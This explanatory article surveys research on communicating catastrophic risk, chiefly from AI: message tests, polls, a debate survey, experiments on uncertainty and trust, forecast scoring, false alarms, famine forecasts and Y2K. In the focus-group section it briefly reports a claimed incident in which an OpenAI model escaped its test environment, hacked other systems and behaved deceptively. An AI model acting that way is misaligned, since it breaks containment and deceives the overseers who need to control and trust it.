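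Social Change Lab also wants to close what it calls a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their willingness to act on it, as it wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, which has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. The Waging Nonviolence article uses the trial to argue for more funding of this kind. An independent replication would therefore be useful. But random assignment and a plan registered in advance limit how far a sponsor's hopes can affect a result. The lab also promised in its proposal to produce evidence for AI safety campaigners, many of whom would have preferred warnings of extinction to do well.

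Research on fear appeals suggests another reason environmental damage did so well. Assurance that an action works seems to matter more than extra fear, and a campaign against a data centre can work. In 2021 Meta proposed a data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Residents petitioned and protested, but the council approved the plan that December. Opponents then won a council majority in local elections, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and by July 2022 the company had given up. People who fear extinction from AI have no similar planning application to oppose. The trial did not test this explanation, but an experiment could, by giving readers of an extinction message a specific bill and a credible account of how it would reduce the risk.

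### Who gives the warning

Supporters of AI regulation often quote the heads of AI companies, reasoning that people who build a technology have little reason to exaggerate its dangers. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested this approach in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

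The August script replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the firm, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real example had made catastrophic risks plausible to people who had considered them speculative.

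Focus groups can show how people reason but are a poor way to measure how many people reason that way. Engagious gives no numbers for the change, different people may have made up the groups in each round, and the script changed in other ways. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some listeners less sceptical, and it said that AI is dehumanising people instead of making them dumber. Participants brought up films such as *2001* and *Terminator*, so the incident may have worked partly by reminding them of stories they already knew. A real event is not always necessary, since a hypothetical nerve-agent attack was the most compelling story in the experiment on AI's victims, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*.

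Distrust of AI companies may also help explain the July result, because people who distrust a company may take its chief executive's warning as advertising. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

Engagious found that participants supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The rules included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that governments would enforce anything. If the finding holds in larger samples, campaigners for these rules do not first have to convince people that AI could kill everyone. The firm names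 no client, and its report reads as advice on how to make the case for regulation, so its "compelling narrative" is worth treating as a hypothesis to test in a trial.

### An hour of argument

A headline or short message gives people little reason to change their minds about extinction, but a longer discussion might. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

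About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The table shows how their estimates of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment changed, grouped by how much they said they already knew about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
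| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The mean answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but with bands this wide, a few people changing their answers can move the median by 20 points.

This self-selected audience began with an average estimate about three times the mean among AI researchers. The event had no comparison group, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the arguments from social pressure to agree with the speaker, although it was anonymous. Soares was also one of the two people who wrote up the results. The ten experts are too few to show much, since the 20% who lowered their estimate were two people.

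Participants also became more confident, especially newcomers, whose average rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that participants had really updated their beliefs. Social pressure could produce the same pattern. Even if the new beliefs were sincere, an hour with one advocate is a weak reason to become more certain about a question on which informed people's estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

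The event shows that extended argument may shift the views of some interested newcomers, which is compatible with extinction ranking last in a test of short messages. It offers no evidence about people who would never attend such a talk, and the survey included no request to take action.

### Concern, likelihood, support and action

By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters they took the danger seriously. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September, after a series of warnings from industry figures, that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Americans were much more worried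 about people using AI to harm others.

In polls, nearly three-quarters of the public are concerned about human extinction from AI, but the danger comes last in campaigners' message tests, which measure something different.

In a YouGov poll in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. But people can be concerned about many dangers at once, and they give AI a much lower priority when they have to rank problems against one another. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When researchers asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons.

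Being concerned about human extinction from AI doesn't show how likely a person thinks it is, and neither does signing a statement warning of it. Headlines can also exaggerate what polls measure. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published in Futurism, reported on a Politico poll about whether AI could destroy humanity, but a person can accept that something could happen without being terrified of it.

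How likely people think extinction is does not determine how much they worry about it. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay on how to reach the public, cites an older survey in which 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. The essay presents this as a puzzle because at least 22% should then worry a lot, but that does not follow. Most people know that they will die and do not think about it every day, and a danger 50 years away that they feel unable to influence is easy to put aside. An answer of "moderately likely" to a question they had never considered may also be little more than a guess.

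If 86% of Americans already favour independent safety standards for AI, a warning of extinction can raise support by at most 14 percentage points, and the Engagious groups suggest that people favour such standards for many other reasons. This support may also be weaker than it looks, because poll questions rarely mention a rule's drawbacks. In CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

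Action is the hardest of the four to get, because it takes time that people could spend on other things. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it matters most. When few voters care strongly about an issue, they say, lobbyists and officials decide it, however large the majority in the polls. They propose campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for broader rules on AI. The last step of this plan is weak, because a law that keeps chatbots from befriending children would satisfy many of the parents the campaign mobilised, and it need not include any test of whether an advanced model could escape control.

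Warnings may also be affecting liberals more than conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The gap resembles the Engagious groups' reaction to the company heads, but the polls cannot show whether warnings caused it. Liberals may have become more suspicious of the technology industry as a whole, or of a government that has promoted AI.

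## What stating uncertainty does to trust

Warnings of catastrophe, such as the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, often don't say how likely the catastrophe is. One common reason is the belief that audiences won't trust a speaker who admits doubt. Many scientists and officials assume this, according to a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, while the philosopher Onora O'Neill has suggested that openness might strengthen trust. In experiments, adding a range to a number reduced trust in the speaker little or not at all, but didn't reliably increase it.

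### Ranges and vague hedges

The most thorough tests come from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first of their four online experiments, 1,122 people in Britain read an official report's figure for unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. One group read only the figure, for example that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read the figure and a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average ratings for all three topics together.

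| Rating | Figure alone | Figure with range | Figure with verbal hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number (1–7) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

People who read the range rightly saw the number as less certain, but their trust in it did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point, although it gave less information than the range. The researchers suspect that a range is precise enough to keep an admission of uncertainty from looking like incompetence.

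In the pooled data from all four experiments (4,249 participants), the range slightly lowered trust in the number (d = −0.15) but not in the source (d = −0.03). The verbal hedge lowered trust in both the number (d = −0.55) and the source (d = −0.21).

Small changes in format also affected trust. In an article reporting that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not measurably lower trust in the number. Writing "±99,000", which means the same thing, did lower it, as did giving the range without the central estimate. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000", a wording journalists often use, considered the figure no more uncertain than readers who saw the number alone.

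People did not see the number as more uncertain when the range was twice as wide as the original, so they seem to have noticed that there was a range without judging its size. This is worrying for anyone describing a catastrophic risk, because the width of the range may be the most important thing to convey.

The team also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw the unemployment rate as "3.9%", as "an estimated 3.9%", or with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" added. Among the 1,531 who completed a short survey, those who saw the range thought the number was slightly less certain, but they trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. About three-quarters of these volunteers were men, about three-quarters had degrees, and most already trusted the statisticians. The BBC test is useful mainly as a check that the online findings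 were not caused by the use of paid surveys.

### Forecasts during the pandemic

Unemployment and tiger numbers can, in principle, be established by counting, but warnings are about the future. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test forecasts that mattered to everyone.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) first reports an experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries in spring 2020. All participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale but had no reliable effect on trust in its producers. A verbal hedge lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and in its producers by 0.12.

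In a second experiment, 2,309 people in Britain read either the average number of daily deaths in the past week (555) or a forecast for the coming week (591), with or without a range (439 to 698 for the past week, 371 to 1,081 for the forecast). People considered the forecast less certain than the estimate of current deaths, but they did not trust it less, and adding the range made no significant difference to trust in either number or in its source. The researchers used real figures to avoid misleading anyone during an emergency, so the forecast had a wider range than the current estimate. They therefore could not fully separate the effect of a number being a forecast from the effect of its wider range.

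In May and June 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner studied more than 6,000 Americans for *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). People who read a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who read it as a single number. Kreps and Kriner concluded that a range may be more honest but "comes at a cost of eroding public confidence".

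The two results can both be true, because Kerr and colleagues asked about the people who had produced a particular number, while the American question was about scientists in general. Pandemic models had also become a partisan issue in the United States, so admitting uncertainty may have sounded like conceding to one side.

Kreps and Kriner's other experiments support this interpretation. Republican criticism of the models, which people seem to have expected, did not change confidence in them. But a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaging the models lowered support for using them to guide reopening by 13%. Cornell University's press release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), also reports that messages stressing the most alarming projections raised support for using the models by 21%, mostly among people with less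 scientific knowledge. The loss of confidence in the headline is a backlash that the researchers feared if the projections proved wrong. The immediate rise in support helps to explain why catastrophic framing appeals to officials who need cooperation quickly.

### Error ranges, gaps and disagreement

A scientist can admit uncertainty by giving a margin of error, pointing to something nobody has studied, or reporting that colleagues disagree. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 48 publications, with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, by the kind of uncertainty in the message. They define a gain as a significant rise in belief in the message, in its credibility or in people's intention to follow its advice, and a loss as a significant fall.

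| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Publications listed with gains | Publications listed with losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error range or probability | A rise of 7–15 cm | 7 | 0 |
| Gap in knowledge | More research is needed | 6 | 7 |
| Science may change | This is the best information at present | 2 | 1 |
| Disagreement | Some experts dispute the finding | 0 | 17 |

Reporting disagreement clearly has the worst results. But this count is crude, because it gives a tiny student experiment the same weight as a national one. The review also includes exceptions to the pattern. In 1995 experiments on chemical hazards, giving a range made people trust the source more but rate its expertise lower. In a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields, reports of disagreement improved people's opinion of the state of scientific knowledge.

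By Gustafson and Rice's coding, only four of the 17 publications counted as losses in the last row found that disagreement lowered the credibility of the message or its source. More often, readers came to think that scientists were less certain, which is what they should conclude from an accurate report of a dispute. The harm comes when the report exaggerates the dispute. Several of the experiments were about a supposed link between vaccines and autism, where presenting two sides as evenly matched makes people doubt something that the evidence has settled.

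*The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared all four kinds of uncertainty in a single experiment. More than 2,200 Americans received messages about climate change, labels on genetically modified food, or dangerous machinery. Only disagreement did significant harm, and only in the messages about climate change.

More recent analyses find even smaller effects on trust. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while giving ranges or reporting disagreement had no reliable effect. Ranges and disagreement did make attitudes slightly less favourable (−0.15 and −0.12), though the figure for ranges came from only three comparisons. Dries, Schneider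 and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, analysed 28 studies of trust in the source and found no overall effect, with null results in 23 of them. Most of the studies used invented communicators, about whom participants had no existing opinion, so a government agency with a long record of broken promises might get a different reaction.

An average effect near zero can also combine opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues found, as the title indicates, that the effect depends on people's prior beliefs. They hypothesized that the better the evidence fits what people already believe, the more admitting uncertainty reduces their trust. Two papers on climate change in Gustafson and Rice's review are consistent with this. In one,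 a numerical range increased trust more among Republicans than among Democrats. In an experiment from the other, it increased trust only among people who doubted climate change.

Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for immigration, so it may not hold for every subject. If it holds for catastrophic risks, a confident warning would please campaigners' supporters, but giving a range would make campaigners more credible to the people they still need to persuade.

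### What "very unlikely" means

The IPCC's authors often use words for probabilities, but they attach a fixed range to each term:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence has its own five-step scale, from very low to very high, so "high confidence" is not a probability.

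In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave American volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the likelihood terms were meant to convey. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC's official ranges. Their answers also varied with their political ideology and their views on climate change. A 2014 study in 24 countries and 17 languages, also led by Budescu, found the same tendency towards 50%.

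In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC wrote that a large abrupt change in the Atlantic overturning circulation was "very unlikely" during this century. This system of ocean currents carries warm water north and helps keep Europe mild. The IPCC defined "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%, but suppose a reader takes it to mean 30%. The IPCC also wrote that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, meaning a probability above 90%, which the same reader might take to mean 70%. Without having read anything false, this reader would be too worried about the ocean currents and too doubtful about the cause of global warming.

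In both studies, printing the numbers in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought people's answers closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart. In the 2009 experiment, it did so regardless of people's politics. It is an easy improvement to make, and the experiments on trust suggest that it would do little harm to the IPCC's credibility.

Adding numbers to the IPCC's likelihood terms cannot make the scale suitable for every catastrophe. "Less than 10%" covers both one chance in 11 and one in 10,000, and the lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both 1% and one in a million. A planner would treat these probabilities very differently if the outcome were the end of civilisation. The ranges also overlap, so anything that is very unlikely is also unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's AI study, the concerned group put the probability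 of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, yet both could call it "unlikely" under the IPCC's rules.

The IPCC has since changed its wording on the Atlantic currents. In 2021 it expressed "medium confidence" that they would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Readers learn more from this wording about how good the evidence is and less about the odds.

### Doubt as a delaying tactic

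Scientists also have reason to be wary of stating uncertainty because companies have used it against them. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The US Surgeon General had concluded five years earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The industry didn't have to disprove this as long as the public thought scientists had not settled the question.

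In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the tactic of emphasising scientific uncertainty from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and found some of the same people involved. One was the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who oversaw medical research funding for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later disputed the evidence on climate change. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a communications plan that defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

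Lobbyists can use a real uncertainty about one question to raise doubt about another. Climate scientists do not know exactly how fast the ice sheets will melt, for example, and a lobbyist can present this as doubt about whether people are warming the planet. Lobbyists can then demand that governments wait for certainty. Governments cannot get that certainty about a long-term risk in time, because the prediction cannot be tested until after the decision it is meant to guide.

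Organised campaigns have also tended to use claims of scientific disagreement, the kind of uncertainty that had the most negative effects in Gustafson and Rice's review. Two 2017 experiments on climate change cited in the review found that people who read such claims underestimated how much scientists agree. Warning people about the tactic beforehand protected them against this effect.

Opponents can exploit even a useful correction, as they did with Hausfather's work on "business as usual", so a scientist might understandably leave out caveats. But omitting them gives opponents a stronger argument, because they can then accuse the scientist of hiding them. Kreps and Kriner's finding that expected criticism had no effect on confidence is mildly encouraging, although one quotation in an experiment only weakly resembles a campaign that lasts for decades.

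A better answer is that uncertainty is not in itself an argument for delay. Suppose that the damage from warming rises with its square. If warming is certain to be 3°C, the damage is 3² = 9 units. If it is equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C, the average warming is still 3°C, but the expected damage is

(2² + 4²) / 2 = 10

Uncertainty about warming raises the expected damage, because warming above the central estimate would add more damage than warming equally far below it would avoid. This assumes that damage rises faster than temperature, which is reasonable for severe warming but not certain. Waiting can still make sense when delay does little harm and better information is likely to arrive soon. A government that wants to wait should argue that both conditions hold, because scientists' uncertainty alone doesn't establish either one.

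Despite the history of organised doubt, not every sceptic is a lobbyist. The critics of RCP8.5, for example, were largely right about emissions, regardless of who quoted them afterwards. A doubt deserves weight if the evidence supports it and it is relevant to the decision.

### When experts are far apart

Most of the reassuring experiments used fairly well-measured quantities. In the first experiment, the ends of the unemployment range were only about 10% apart. The top of the forecast range for COVID-19 deaths was nearly three times the bottom, and the top of the widest range, for the fall in unemployment, was about 13 times the bottom. The nuclear experts' answers were spread more widely than that, and the concerned and sceptical groups in the AI study were much further apart.

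Statistical error ranges and spreads of expert opinion differ in source as well as width. Statisticians calculate an error range from a sample, using a method others can check. A spread of expert opinion looks the same on the page, but it comes from people who disagree about how the world works. A writer can report the nuclear survey as "5%, with a range of 1% to 18.5%" or as "experts disagree about whether the risk is closer to 1% or 18.5%". Both are fair summaries, but the first uses the form of uncertainty that harms trust least in Gustafson and Rice's review, and the second uses the form that harms it most. A numerical range could therefore protect trust partly because readers mistake disagreement among experts for measurement error.

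Researchers know little about how audiences respond to statements of deep uncertainty, where there are no agreed probabilities. Lammers and colleagues (2024) reviewed 413 experimental studies of uncertainty communication and found that few dealt with it. They attribute this partly to the dominant theories, which start from probabilities and so suit milder kinds of uncertainty.

Gustafson and Rice's review includes a 2019 experiment on sea-level rise in which giving a range increased people's trust in the scientists. The gain disappeared when the message added that some effects were impossible to predict. People seem to accept uncertainty more readily when it has limits, and a forecast of human extinction from AI has no agreed limits.

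Van der Bles and colleagues point out that it is reasonable for people to rely less on a number once they learn how uncertain it is. Someone who hears that informed estimates of a risk run from near zero to above 10% should not put much weight on the figure in the middle. But people can trust a number less without losing trust in the person who reports it, and a good message about such a risk would have that effect.

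The other study, published in 2018, suggests that this is possible. It found that people trusted scientists more when the scientists explained the limits of their earthquake risk estimate. Earthquakes are also rare, destructive and impossible to predict precisely, but people know from experience that they happen, so a seismologist who admits uncertainty does not have to convince them that the danger is real.

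## What happens when a predicted catastrophe does not arrive

If a seismologist gives a 10% chance of a major earthquake within ten years, the ten years will probably pass without one. Even so, people who spent money on preparations may feel misled, critics may call the seismologist an alarmist, and the next warning may get less attention. This problem is more severe for warnings of human extinction, because people can only ever look back on periods in which extinction did not happen.

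### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments usually grade people with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. A single score reveals little, so judges average the scores over many questions. Forecasters can expect their best average if they state the probabilities they really believe.

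The method needs questions with clear answers. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), tournament organisers write specific questions with a deadline and an outcome anyone can verify, such as whether a country will enter a recession in the next year. The paper also warns that skill at these questions may not carry over to less clearly defined ones.

Whether humans go extinct this century has a clear answer, but the Brier score still fails as a way to compare a forecaster who puts the chance at 1% with one who puts it at 10%.

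| | 1% forecast | 10% forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score if humanity survives | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Probability the forecast gave to survival | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last row shows how much a quiet century would reveal. Survival is slightly more probable on the first forecast, by a factor of

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

If humanity survives the century, someone who began by thinking forecasts of 10% and 1% for extinction equally credible should favour the lower one by only about 52 to 48. Extinction would favour the higher forecast by a factor of ten, but nobody would be left to compare them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's AI study, the concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Even with a gap this large, the absence of a catastrophe by 2100 would favour the sceptics by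 a factor of only 1.25.

The argument that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong is weak, because every generation able to make it has survived, whether the risk it faced was tiny or large.

Quiet periods count against forecasts with high probabilities and short deadlines. If one person gave a catastrophe a 95% chance by a certain date and another gave it 1%, a quiet outcome is about 20 times as likely under the second forecast (0.99 / 0.05). A long quiet period can also count against a high annual risk. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk had been a constant 5% a year, the chance of so long a gap would have been under 2%. At 1% a year it would have been 44%, and at 0.25% a year, the rate implied by the nuclear experts' median, 82%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a 5% annual risk, but it barely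 helps distinguish 1% from 0.25%.

### What false alarms do to the next warning

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not occur. Many officials worry about the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard false alarms stop responding to real ones.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory for *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive a strong electric shock at a certain time, let them watch a clock, and then cancelled the shock. He measured their fear by their heart rate and skin conductance. Volunteers reacted less strongly when he threatened them again, especially if he had presented the cancelled shock as very likely or the new threat resembled the old one. Explaining why he had cancelled the shock did not restore his credibility. In other experiments, volunteers could protect themselves during three minutes of staged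 warnings, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the warnings began.

A laboratory volunteer who is warned of a shock that never comes has good reason to stop believing the experimenter, who decides whether to deliver it. People who hear a storm warning know that the forecaster doesn't control the weather, so a false alarm may reduce trust less outside the laboratory.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false-alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, Simmons and Sutter expected 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Issuing more warnings would catch more tornadoes, but the extra false alarms would lead fewer people to respond. They estimated that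 the two effects were about the same size, so the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

Casualty figures are only indirect evidence of how people respond to false alarms, and surveys that asked people what they did have produced conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties where a larger share of tornado warnings were false. That share did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, which makes it harder to attribute their behaviour to distrust. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, about 30% of whom lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false.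 They found no link between the share of false warnings in a county and protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act.

An experiment can control how many false alarms people experience. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20% (1,000 / 5,000). Most participants received computer advice that recommended salting at a different threshold in each group. Half of these groups also saw the probability of freezing.

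The table is based on 354 students who either received advice or were in a control group that got a forecast without advice. The control group has no row. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1 means participants followed the advice no more often than the control group would have by chance.

| Computer advised salt at | Recommendations that were false alarms | Trust: advice only | Trust: advice and probability | Compliance: advice only | Compliance: advice and probability |
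| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Trust was about 0.4 points higher in the group with the fewest false alarms than in the group with the most, a moderate effect of nearly half a standard deviation. But compliance was lowest in the group with the fewest false alarms, where the computer often failed to recommend salt on nights that needed it.

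In the experiment, showing people the probability worked better than issuing fewer warnings. Raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions, and reduced the expected cost by about $16 a night. Showing the probability at the 20% threshold improved compliance and reduced the expected cost by about $59 a night. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the research, reaches the same conclusion. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experimental study, also found that flat recommendations were more vulnerable to false alarms than stated probabilities, and that explaining how the forecaster arrived at a recommendation was no substitute for giving the numbers.

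The cry-wolf effect is probably real but moderate, and some surveys find none. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that when a hazard has a high false-alarm ratio, warnings become less effective over time at prompting people to act early. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied hurricane evacuations, have suggested that people react differently to a single false alarm than to repeated ones, and that they will respond just as readily to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. Breznitz's volunteers were less willing to trust the next warning. In Nautilus's *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident of Carnation, a Washington State town with a history of false dam sirens, said that another siren would still cause a rush of panic, but that she would wait to find out whether it was real, a delay that could be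 fatal if the dam were failing.

None of this research covers once-in-a-generation warnings about something that has never happened, but the arithmetic of the salting experiment still applies. Even at the best possible threshold, nearly two-thirds of the recommendations were false alarms, because the precaution was much cheaper than the loss. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth taking at a probability of 2%, and 49 of every 50 such warnings will be false alarms. A speaker who states the 2% probability tells the audience to expect this, but a campaigner who says "act now, or 100 million people will die" will look wrong if nobody acts and nobody dies.

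### Famine forecasts and the year-2000 problem

When a predicted catastrophe does not arrive, it can be hard to tell whether this is because the warning was wrong, because people acted on it, or because a real but small risk did not materialise.

The best-known failed prediction is in the biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which began by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs". Famines in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed millions of people that decade, far fewer than forecast. Ehrlich also could not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted high-yielding varieties developed by the agronomist Norman Borlaug and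 his colleagues in Mexico.

There is little reason to credit the warning in *The Population Bomb* with preventing the famine. The book said that no programme could avert mass starvation, and India had already imported 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. In 2009, Paul and Anne Ehrlich said that the book's scenarios had been stories to help readers think about the future, and that using them had been a tactical error. That is a fair defence of the scenarios, but it does not cover the book's opening lines, which made a dated forecast that failed.

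Ehrlich also lost a more precise bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet him that the prices of five metals of Ehrlich's choice, adjusted for inflation, would fall over the next ten years. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07. The bet was a good way to test their dispute, but one bet is a small sample. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most of the ten-year periods since 1900.

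Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned that this year-2000 problem could disrupt banks, power supplies and government payments. Common estimates put worldwide spending on repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little happened on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

The Year 2000 computer problem was real. Before 2000, engineers set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems and some of them failed, and some shops' card machines rejected cards that expired in 2000. A few problems still occurred at the date change or soon afterwards. The Pentagon temporarily lost the ability to process information from some spy satellites, and a faulty program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's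 syndrome.

The sceptics' best evidence that too much was spent on Year 2000 computer repairs is that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less and did not suffer much more. The economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary and that organisations could have waited to repair less important systems until they failed. Countries that started late may have fared well partly because they depended less on old custom-built software and benefited from products that manufacturers had already repaired elsewhere. But this does not justify the strongest warnings, which predicted chaos wherever repairs were incomplete. The danger to critical systems was real, but some of the money was probably wasted.

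Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish a prevented catastrophe from one that was never coming:

| Evidence | Famine forecast | Year-2000 problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the warning say what would prevent the harm? | No, it said nothing would | Yes, repairing the programs |
| Did the remedy follow from the warning? | No, the new seeds came first | Yes, mostly |
| Did the danger show up in tests or early cases? | Partly, in India's food shortages of the mid-1960s | Yes, in tests and early failures |
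| Did people without the remedy suffer? | Not on the predicted scale | Some did, but far less than many had warned |

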